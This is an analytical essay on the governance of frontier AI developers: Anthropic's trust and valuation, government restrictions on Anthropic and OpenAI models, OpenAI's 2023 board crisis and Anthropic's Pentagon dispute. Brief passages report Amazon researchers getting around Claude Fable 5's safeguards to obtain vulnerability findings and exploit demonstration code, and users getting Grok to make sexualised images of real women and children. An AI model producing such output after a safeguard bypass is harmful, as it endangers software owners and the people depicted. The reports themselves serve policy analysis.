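PitchBook, which sells data and research to investors, gave Anthropic 8.0 out of 10 for governance in June but also called it a "structural risk". It thought the score could be anywhere from 5.5 to 8.5 once the prospectus came out. Governance makes up a fifth of PitchBook's overall rating, so a drop to 5.5 would have cut that rating from 8.2 to 7.7.

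The half-point drop cannot reliably be converted into dollars, because the prices investors pay do not follow the ratings. PitchBook calculated that investors were paying $118 billion per rating point for Anthropic, which would make the drop worth about $59 billion, but $178 billion per point for OpenAI and only $15 billion for Databricks, a data software company with a better rating than either. PitchBook also gave Anthropic credit for being a single company that is simpler than OpenAI, which has nothing to do with whether outsiders can restrain its managers.

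Some investors find the structure attractive. The financial planner Neela Hummel praised Anthropic for separating "economics and stewardship", with public shareholders getting the profits while the trust elects most of the board, according to How Is Incorruptible Going?'s *Neela Hummel on Anthropic* (2026). Hummel runs a wealth management firm certified as a B Corp, and presumably has clients who already want to invest in responsible businesses. Enough such investors could support the share price, but a company worth over a trillion dollars also has to attract investors who care mainly about returns.

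Other professionals did not mention governance in their arguments about the price. Tomasz Tunguz of the venture capital firm Theory Ventures told investors, in remarks that Fried quotes, that Anthropic's fast growth, high margins and operating profit supported a very high valuation. He cited its $637 billion of computing commitments and the lack of any guarantee that customers would stay as the case against. A governance check that kept customers loyal would help with customer retention, but Tunguz did not make that connection.

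### Why valuations cannot settle the question

A governance discount would have to be large to stand out from disagreements about growth. Suppose two developers have the same revenue today, and investors expect one to grow 50% a year and the other 60%. After three years, the second would have 21% more revenue if those forecasts are right. If investors value both on their revenue at that point, an error of ten percentage points in the annual growth forecast would hide a governance discount of about a fifth.

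Professional forecasts for Anthropic vary too widely to detect a governance discount of a few per cent. In June 2026, PitchBook estimated the company's fair value to be as low as $180 billion in its pessimistic scenario and as high as $1.65 trillion in its optimistic one, depending mainly on Anthropic's revenue in 2030 and the share of it spent on computing.

In the weeks after the listing, Anthropic's market value fell by about two-fifths before the end of November, although the trust and the founders kept the same powers. Investors' change of mind lowered the company's value by far more than any plausible discount for trustees.

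### What a share-price study could show

Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, researchers can look for the effect of governance in sudden price changes instead of in the overall valuation. In an event study, they use the movements of the market and similar companies to estimate how much a share would normally have moved that day, and attribute the rest to the day's news. If Anthropic's shares fell 6% when the market and other AI companies' shares implied a fall of 2%, they would attribute the other 4 percentage points to the news.

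This works only if the news is a surprise and nothing else important happens at the same time. The announcement of the founders' special votes would have been a poor candidate even if Anthropic had already been listed, because the press had reported the plan weeks before the S-1 came out, along with much other news about the listing.

Random movements are a bigger difficulty. If Anthropic's shares typically moved 5% a day for reasons unrelated to the rest of the market, a single event would need to move them by about 10% before researchers could be confident that the change was not chance. For a company worth $1 trillion, that is $100 billion. With 25 similar events, researchers could detect an average effect of about 2%, but Anthropic's trustees are supposed to intervene only rarely, so 25 comparable decisions could take decades.

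A share price reaction to a charter change would be easier to interpret than a reaction to a delayed model. If the trustees held back a model and the shares fell, investors might be reacting to the lost sales, to the news that the model was dangerous, or to learning that the trustees were willing to use their power. Only the last reaction is a judgement about governance. Researchers could partly isolate it by comparing the fall with the change in share price when managers delayed a similar model on their own initiative.

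A charter change could alter the trustees' power without affecting any current product. For example, Anthropic might unexpectedly announce that founders and employees could no longer jointly overrule the trust. A rise in the share price would suggest that investors expected a stronger check to bring in more than it cost, perhaps by attracting customers and staff. A fall would suggest the opposite, or that they thought the stronger trust would protect the public at shareholders' expense, as its designers intended in extreme cases.

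OpenAI, which filed confidentially for its own listing in June 2026, may give researchers a second company to study. The OpenAI Foundation can halt a release that management wants. If it did so after OpenAI's shares began trading, researchers could compare investors' reactions to that decision and to a similar one by Anthropic's trustees.

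## How regulators have treated checked and founder-controlled developers

The main cases of 2025 and 2026 do not suggest that outside checks led officials to trust a developer more. If they had, Anthropic and OpenAI, the two checked developers, should have faced fewer demands than founder-controlled developers, won approvals faster or had more say over the rules. But OpenAI's nonprofit gave two state attorneys general a reason to supervise the company, and in June 2026 the US government restricted new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

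### The attorneys general and OpenAI

American states supervise charities, so OpenAI had to satisfy officials in Delaware, where its nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it works, before it could restructure. Delaware's attorney general legally represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. Attorney General Kathy Jennings began her review in October 2024 and announced more than a year later that she would not object to the restructuring, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

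Besides keeping the board under the nonprofit's control, Jennings obtained a rule that directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh those interests.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, added continuing supervision. His agreement with OpenAI (California Attorney General, 2025) requires 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a new mission or weaker rights to appoint directors. The company's senior managers must be available to meet his office every quarter. He can hire experts, at the nonprofit's expense, to review major changes. The agreement ends only if both sides consent.

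The agreement requires notice of changes but gives the attorneys general no veto, so one who disliked a change would probably have to sue. The nonprofit also keeps control only while it holds a special class of shares, which its own board can give up. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that critics saw many loopholes in the deal. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition that had opposed the plan, counted 20 concessions and called the result a substantial improvement on the first proposal, but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

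OpenAI's case counts against the idea that checks ease dealings with regulators. The company spent a year negotiating over its structure while its investors' deadlines approached, and it still has to report to the office of California Attorney General Rob Bonta. Anthropic, which has no nonprofit parent, gave its founders special votes in 2026 without any reported review of this kind.

But the attorneys general intervened because OpenAI wanted to loosen the nonprofit's check on it. If OpenAI had left the nonprofit's powers alone, it would have avoided most of the negotiation. Customers also have more reason to trust a check that takes a year of negotiation with two states to change, so some of the burden is necessary to make the commitment credible.

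### The order to withdraw Anthropic's models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

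The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. According to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), Amazon took its concerns to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who already knew about Mythos because large banks planned to use it. Amazon is a large shareholder in Anthropic and sells access to its models, so it had little reason to want them banned.

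In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. It later tested other models and found that all of them, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. The government had not published its order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* examined the case, so outsiders had only Anthropic's account of the order.

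Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations had joined Anthropic's staff in testing Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. This cooperation did not win Anthropic time to fix the problem before the order took effect.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Its secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export the models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted more harmless programming work. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic took on new obligations, promising the government earlier access to important models, staff to work alongside its evaluators, and computing power for its research.

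### OpenAI's limited release

Two White House offices then asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US government had never asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the company had expected a staggered release, but had not expected the government to approve each customer or only about 20 partners to have access at first.

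The limited release began on 26 June, and the public got the model on 9 July. When Mills reported that the administration had cleared the wider release, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted".

OpenAI fared better than Anthropic because it did not have to withdraw a model customers were already using. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its restrictions as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* questioned whether they were voluntary, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. That think tank often opposes the administration, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also concluded that developers now needed approval in practice. Its author had warned of this when Trump signed his June order on AI.

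Both companies have a check, so having one cannot explain why the government treated them differently. Timing is a more likely reason. Officials could ask OpenAI to hold back a model it had not yet released, but they learned of the problem with Fable after its launch.

It also does not follow that checks attract restrictions. Anthropic said Mythos 5 was better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and officials worried about cyberattacks would naturally start with the most capable models, whoever controlled their developers. In July the administration extended its control to future releases and began deciding who could have early access to them, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

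The written rules might show whether officials give any credit for independent directors, but by mid-October the administration had still not published its framework for testing models (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

### The investigations of Grok

xAI's worst trouble with regulators began around the new year of 2026, when users of Elon Musk's social network X got its Grok model to turn photographs of real women, and some of children, into sexualised images. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one two weeks later. In California, Bonta began his own investigation and sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop producing such images.

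| Model | Control of developer | Restriction | When it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Checked, before the founders' votes | Withdrawn worldwide from 12 June 2026 | 1 July, earlier for some US users of Mythos |
| GPT-5.6 | Checked | Limited to selected partners from 26 June 2026 | 9 July |
| Grok | Founder control | Blocked in Indonesia and Malaysia from January 2026 | Within about three weeks |

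Anthropic therefore lost access to far more of its market than xAI did, for a similar length of time. But the table leaves out the investigations of Grok, which can last for years and end in fines or permanent changes to a product.

The US government was much more relaxed about Grok. On the day Ofcom opened its investigation, Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, announced that the department would add Grok to its internal networks. The timing suggests that he was not judging developers by their safeguards alone.

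### Governance, conduct and politics

OpenAI's restructuring is the only one of these cases in which governance clearly caused the official treatment, and there it brought more supervision. Bonta's dealings with OpenAI and xAI are a useful comparison because he handled both within three months. He negotiated over OpenAI's board because a charity controlled the company, and he investigated xAI because of what Grok produced. OpenAI's conduct mattered too, since the agreement commits the company to keep reducing risks to teenagers.

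The images Grok produced are the best explanation for the action against it. Governments with very different politics objected to them, and would have objected even if independent trustees had chosen xAI's directors. Nonprofit control did not protect OpenAI in a similar situation in 2023, when Italy's data protection authority objected to its handling of personal data and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks.

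The order against Anthropic is harder to explain by conduct alone. Amazon had found a real way around the safeguards, but if weaker models could do the same things, withdrawing Fable did little to stop attackers. Officials may have panicked. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research organisation FAR.AI, told Axios that the government's decisions felt "very ad hoc".

Politics may also have played a part. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025). Anthropic had opposed the administration's plan for a ten-year ban on state AI laws and backed a California safety law. Its dispute with the Pentagon followed in early 2026. After the export-control order, Hegseth posted that his department had been right to throw Anthropic out "forever",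 Fortune (2026) reported.

One commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that officials were not seriously frightened by the model and were using the law against a company they disliked. Even some opponents of Anthropic's approach to regulation objected to the order. The R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* quotes an essay in which Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer called such use of export controls arbitrary and warned that it would make companies delay new models.

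But some evidence suggests that the order was not purely political. Commerce lifted it in less than three weeks, and the White House also restricted the model of OpenAI, which was on better terms with the administration. Hegseth welcomed the order, but that does not show he caused it. Hostility to Anthropic could have made officials quicker to act and less willing to hear the company's side first, even if their concern about security was genuine.

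Anthropic warned in its S-1 that its public positions could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. The risks it listed include investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government contracts and visa decisions, and a return of the export controls. Lawyers routinely add such warnings, and The News International's *Anthropic warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO* (2026) compares Anthropic's with one in SpaceX's filing. Anthropic's warning deserves more weight than most because some of the events it describes had already happened.

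The passage attributes the hostility toward Anthropic to the company's stated values, its policy advocacy and its executives' statements. None of these depends on the trust, and a founder with the same opinions could provoke the same hostility. Musk fell out with Trump in June 2025, and Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies. However, a founder who can decide alone may find it easier to settle a dispute. The trust could make it harder for Anthropic's managers to reverse a position if doing so would compromise the company's public purpose, which would make a political dispute more damaging.

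### Influence over the rules

Officials do listen to Anthropic. The company says it worked with the US government for ten weeks on the approach behind Trump's executive order of 2 June, which set up a voluntary system for testing new models. But the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order, so helping to shape the system did not immediately protect the company.

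Anthropic's record in California is similarly hard to interpret. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) contrasts the company's opposition to SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, with its support for SB 53, a much weaker bill that became law. Both outcomes matched the positions Lansing describes. But Anthropic had become more favourable to SB 1047 after it was amended, and other large developers had also opposed that bill, so officials may have listened to the industry as a whole.

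Founder-controlled companies also help write the rules. After the export-control episode, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which is founder-controlled. These companies can contribute, regardless of who elects their directors, because they have relevant expertise and sell the products concerned.

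### The European code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to meet their duties under the AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft signed all of it in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

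Both checked developers signed in full, as did only one of the three founder-controlled developers, Google. With five companies, this difference could easily be chance, and Google's signature shows that founder control doesn't prevent a developer from signing.

Signing gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies with the law. The European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, while other developers must find their own ways to show compliance and may have to answer more questions. The Commission can also take a company's commitments into account when it sets a fine, which can be up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue. For a company with revenue of $60 billion, the maximum would be $1.8 billion. But any developer can get these benefits by signing, whether or not outsiders choose its board.

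The code does include governance requirements. Signatories must make someone responsible for judging whether they manage the most serious risks adequately, and must report the results to the board or an equivalent body, as Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) explain in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. A report that finds problems should have more effect if management cannot remove the directors who receive it.

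### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceX and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments, with Trump (law firm Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). Trump had attacked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, online that month as a "perfect little angel", but the company joined on the same terms as the others.

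Each company must form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies must choose auditors before those standards are settled.

Uniform duties could give a developer that is already prepared a temporary advantage. Suppose that a checked developer's audits delay each release by one week, while a founder-controlled competitor has no audits and no delay. If a new rule requires both to have audits, the competitor loses four weeks on its next release while it sets up a system, and one week on each release after that. The checked developer goes from one week behind to three weeks ahead on that release, and the two are level on every later one.

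It is not clear that the checked developers are the best prepared. Gomez and colleagues found in late 2025 that frontier developers mostly bought outside tests of particular models and security certificates, and found little sign that anyone was checking their governance as a whole. Anthropic has since given its trust the right to request outside reviews of its risk reports. But internal audit is standard at publicly traded companies, so Google and Meta have long experience of it, though not necessarily with catastrophic risks.

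The effect will also depend on what the auditors examine. Gomez and colleagues rate governance audits, which examine matters such as who can halt a release, as cheap and unlikely to slow development. Audits of the models need scarce specialists and can delay a launch. If the accord requires only governance audits, an unprepared developer will catch up quickly.

Requiring every company to hire an auditor also makes having one less useful as a signal. If all six companies must hire one, customers would need the auditors to publish results that reveal differences between the companies.

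After the June order, Anthropic asked for strong regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers. The request fits the handicap argument better than the idea that regulators reward checks, because a company that already pays for precautions gains when its competitors have to pay for them too. Sacks' accusation of regulatory capture rests on similar reasoning. But Anthropic would also gain this way if its founders had chosen the same precautions without a trust.

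## OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

Most of the evidence so far comes from times when nobody was using a check on a developer, but OpenAI's board used one on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, without warning investors, customers or staff. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and by 21 November the board had agreed to take him back.

Many of the details emerged in a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an early funder, accused Altman and others of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission. The participants testified under oath, but some had a great deal at stake. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who voted to dismiss Altman, testified that his OpenAI shares were worth about $7 billion (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

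### The board's power and its reasons

A nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, and the nonprofit's board was "the overall governing body for all OpenAI activities", according to OpenAI's (2023) announcement of the dismissal. Investors could not elect or remove directors. According to the technology news site GeekWire, Microsoft invested $13 billion over several years and could veto certain major changes, such as a merger, but had no board seat.

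The board had six members: Altman, his co-founders Greg Brockman and Sutskever, and three independent directors who held no shares in the company (Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner). Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but it did not seem feasible until a majority of directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam", according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. That happened only after several directors had left for various reasons. The board had the same legal power throughout, so a customer could not have known from OpenAI's charter when the directors were willing to use that power.

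The board's public explanation was that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". It gave no examples, but some emerged in later testimony. At the independent directors' request, Sutskever had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Toner and McCauley testified that they had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Altman told the court that he was honest and that he regretted the "misunderstandings" with the board.

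### The five days

The four directors signed the dismissal on Thursday 16 November and told Murati that night that she would be interim chief executive. On Friday she warned Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. Altman recalls telling the directors that a blog post was "a terrible way to execute it" (Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). Within hours, several researchers resigned, as did Brockman, whom the board had removed as chairman but wanted to keep as an employee.

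On Saturday Microsoft's lawyers prepared a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and his colleagues. The directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he opposed the merger and that the other directors were more supportive. He said Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks soon ended.

By Sunday the board had replaced Murati, who wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. That night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced he was prepared to hire Altman and key members of his team.

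On Monday employees sent the board a letter threatening to join Altman at Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. By the end of the day 747 of the 770 employees (97%) had signed it, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, three days after helping to dismiss Altman.

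On Tuesday night OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return, according to 404 Media's *OpenAI Announces Sam Altman Is Returning as CEO With a 'New Board'*. Of the directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. Altman did not rejoin the board until March 2024, after an outside review of his dismissal.

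### The WilmerHale review

The law firm WilmerHale carried out the review, interviewing dozens of people and examining more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's published summary, WilmerHale found that the old board had the authority to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct did not require it. It also found that the directors had acted hastily, without conducting a full inquiry, hearing Altman's side or warning important partners, and that they had not expected to destabilise the company.

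WilmerHale also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The crisis therefore did not test whether a board would hold back a dangerous product when doing so would hurt the company. Musk's lawyers did claim that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Sutskever's memo had raised the same matter, but he had relied on what Murati told him and later admitted that he did not know whether the review had taken place.

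OpenAI did not publish the full report, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) noted. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence, but outsiders cannot compare the published summary with the evidence.

### How customers, staff and investors reacted

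In the best-known report about customers, The Information cited one unnamed person as saying that more than 100 OpenAI customers had contacted Anthropic over the weekend. Other unnamed people told it that customers had approached Google Cloud and the AI developer Cohere. These enquiries don't establish that any customers left, and outsiders couldn't tell what proportion 100 represented because, as Tech Monitor noted, OpenAI had not disclosed how many businesses it served.

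Few customers spoke publicly. Charlie Dolan, the founder of DSQ Solutions, said his company had chosen OpenAI "because of its perceived stability" and discussed switching to Microsoft's Azure, Fortune (2023) reported. *OpenAI turmoil pushes customers to diversify* found that companies were not dropping their contracts, though some wanted to depend less on OpenAI. Altman told staff when he returned that OpenAI "did not lose a single customer", but the message, which OpenAI published, contained no supporting figures.

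Where customers turned suggests that they feared disruption more than outside checks. Some looked to Azure, which offered OpenAI's own models from a steadier supplier. Others called Anthropic, which had described its own outside check, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, in detail only two months earlier, though many of these customers had probably never heard of the trust.

The employees' letter is certainly real, but the signatories' motives are less clear. The Associated Press obtained a copy but could not confirm that every signature came from an employee, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). The signatories told the directors that they were "incapable of overseeing OpenAI", Sun Journal reported. A columnist for Fortune (2023) had heard that a venture capital firm helped to draft the letter, but named no source.

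Employees also had money at risk. According to news reports, the venture capital firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Suppose an employee hoped to sell $2 million of shares and thought the sale had a 90% chance of going ahead under Altman but 30% without him. Reinstating Altman would raise that employee's expected proceeds by 0.6 × $2 million = $1.2 million, whatever they thought of the board's reasons.

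Microsoft's offer then lowered the financial risk of threatening to leave. Nadella later confirmed that Microsoft had put the cost of absorbing the team at roughly $25 billion, or about $32 million for each of the 770 employees, including compensation for OpenAI shares they had not yet earned. Employees may not have known the figure, but Salesforce was also publicly offering to match researchers' pay, according to Fortune (2023). The letter is therefore weak evidence of how many would have left if they had stood to lose money. Not everyone was motivated by money, however. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about his shares and did not want the company to be destroyed.

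Investors left less of a public record. Fortune (2023) reported that Vinod Khosla, whose firm had invested in OpenAI, asked online whether the board's meeting had been legal. The Information cited unnamed people in reporting that other investors hoped for Altman's return. None of the investors gained control of the board. According to Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI's ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company's rivals*, the press reported in late November that even the enlarged board would have no seats for Microsoft or the venture capital firms.

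On Friday, Microsoft said publicly that it remained committed to Murati and her team, according to O'Brien (2023). By Monday, Nadella was demanding changes to OpenAI's governance and complaining that "surprises are bad", according to Jones (2023), *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*. Court records show that he and his colleagues then texted Altman their opinions of possible directors. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, firmly rejected Diane Greene, a former head of Google Cloud, according to GeekWire's *Strong, strong no*. GeekWire also reported Nadella's testimony that OpenAI's board could have ignored this advice. Microsoft ended up with a non-voting observer on the board, but it had also influenced who would supervise its most important partner.

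### Whether the check itself did the harm

Critics of checked governance can argue that customers were right to be afraid. Ordinary boards also dismiss chief executives, but they answer to stockholders, who want the business to survive, while OpenAI's directors answered to a mission. When executives warned them that the company would collapse without Altman, Toner replied, according to Sutskever, that this could be consistent with the mission. Customers of such a company have to consider that its directors might sacrifice the business for the mission.

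In the earlier example of a customer who fears hold-up, a check raised the expected yield of the customer's system from 68 to 84 by making fair terms more likely. If the check also created a 5% chance that the supplier would collapse and leave the system worthless, the expected yield would be 0.95 × 84 = 79.8, still well above 68. The customer would be better off without the check only if the chance of collapse exceeded about 19%. A risk that high may have seemed realistic during the weekend of the crisis, but it is very high for a normal year.

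Defenders of checks reply that the board caused the panic by handling the dismissal badly. The strongest evidence is that both interim chief executives it appointed wanted better reasons. Murati pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* reports that Shear threatened to resign unless they showed him evidence of wrongdoing. Nadella could not get clear answers either, and told the court it was "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*.

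Toner partly blames Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence against Altman but did not tell her staff that she had. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". But the directors had given Murati less than a day's notice and not secured her support. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and the board "inexperienced". He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

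Some secrecy was hard to avoid. Sutskever kept his memo from Altman because he thought Altman would make the discussions disappear. A board that consults widely before dismissing a powerful chief executive gives that person time to rally staff and investors. That risk does not explain why the directors said so little once the dismissal was public, when they could have given examples and told employees what would happen to the share sale.

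Even a well-explained dismissal would have faced the same financial pressures. Toner testified that Microsoft's offer to hire everyone "changed the calculus" for the board, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI*. Even if the directors kept control of the company, they could not stop its staff from rebuilding it elsewhere. Any developer that pays employees largely in shares, including Anthropic, could face a similar revolt if a governance check threatened the value of those shares.

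The board's poor preparation and explanation probably caused most of the disruption, since even the people it had chosen to run OpenAI would not defend its decision. One case is not enough to show that a better-prepared board would have won, but it does suggest that directors need the support of senior staff and a plan for keeping the company running before they fire a chief executive.

### What OpenAI's later growth shows

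OpenAI's valuation rose more than fivefold between October 2024 and May 2026, so the crisis did no obvious lasting damage to its business. This growth is weak evidence that checks are harmless, because the board backed down before most employees or customers had to decide whether to leave. It also does not show that customers welcomed the check's failure. ChatGPT's popularity and better models could explain the growth on their own.

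Some damage may be hard to see. OpenAI's market share fell after 2023. Customers who began using a second supplier because of the crisis could have contributed to the fall, but so could improvements in competitors' models.

Altman also told staff that OpenAI had not lost a single employee, but that changed within months. Sutskever left in about May 2024, later saying he had a new research idea, and Murati announced her departure that September, according to Fortune (2024). Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety, left after OpenAI told her in late 2024 that it was dissolving her team. She testified that the directors who joined after the crisis lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. The crisis may have contributed to these departures, but Campbell and Sutskever gave other reasons for leaving.

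### Whether an unused check can earn trust

OpenAI's staff and customers had now seen the board use its power and fail. Fortune (2025) reported that a former employee, in a court filing that year, called OpenAI's charter and mission "a facade to manipulate its workforce and the public". Anthropic's trust is hard for outsiders to judge for a different reason. There is no public record of its trustees overruling management, which may mean that they have had no need to or that they are unwilling.

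The more often a working check would visibly intervene, the more a quiet period should worry a customer. Suppose a customer initially thinks a check has a 50% chance of working. If a working check would lead to a public intervention in 10% of years, and a useless one never would, five quiet years should lower that estimate to about 37%. If a working check would intervene in only 1% of years, the estimate should fall only to about 49%. Quiet years are therefore weak evidence about a check meant for rare emergencies, and they cannot raise a customer's confidence unless the customer has some other sign that the check is making managers behave better.

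Directors can show that their check on management works without dismissing anyone. They can commission an outside review and publish the results, or delay a release and explain why. OpenAI's old board had trouble delaying releases because management did not always tell it about them in advance. If the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee halted the release of a minor product, with a public explanation ready, customers would learn more about the check than from the committee's charter. The directors would also get some practice before facing a decision on which the whole company depended.

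## Anthropic's negotiations with the Pentagon and with rival developers

In early 2026 the Pentagon threatened to blacklist Anthropic unless it dropped two limits on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic refused, and the government blacklisted it. The dispute is the best available test of whether a known commitment helps a developer bargain with a party powerful enough to punish it. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, began a different negotiation by asking competitors to slow down together.

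### From a $200 million contract to a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The usage policy for these agencies was looser than the commercial one, allowing offensive hacking, for example, but it always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks and attacks targets by itself. These limits caused no trouble at first, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

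That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a new term that would let the Pentagon use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei told Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons alone, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered his staff to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

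Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The threats were hard to reconcile because they implied that Anthropic was both a danger and indispensable. On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept.

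The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving those that relied on them six months to do so. Hegseth then barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, even work unrelated to defence. Formal designations under two laws followed in early March, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

### Two courts and two laws

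| | Designation under the older law | Designation under the 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Who might create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
| Decision | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, 25 September 2026, by 2–1 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael complained that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage. Lin also overturned Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

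The appeals judges saw the same refusal differently. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because of the company's opinions about regulation. The broader wording of the 2018 law probably also helped the government, because "any person" includes companies that are not adversaries.

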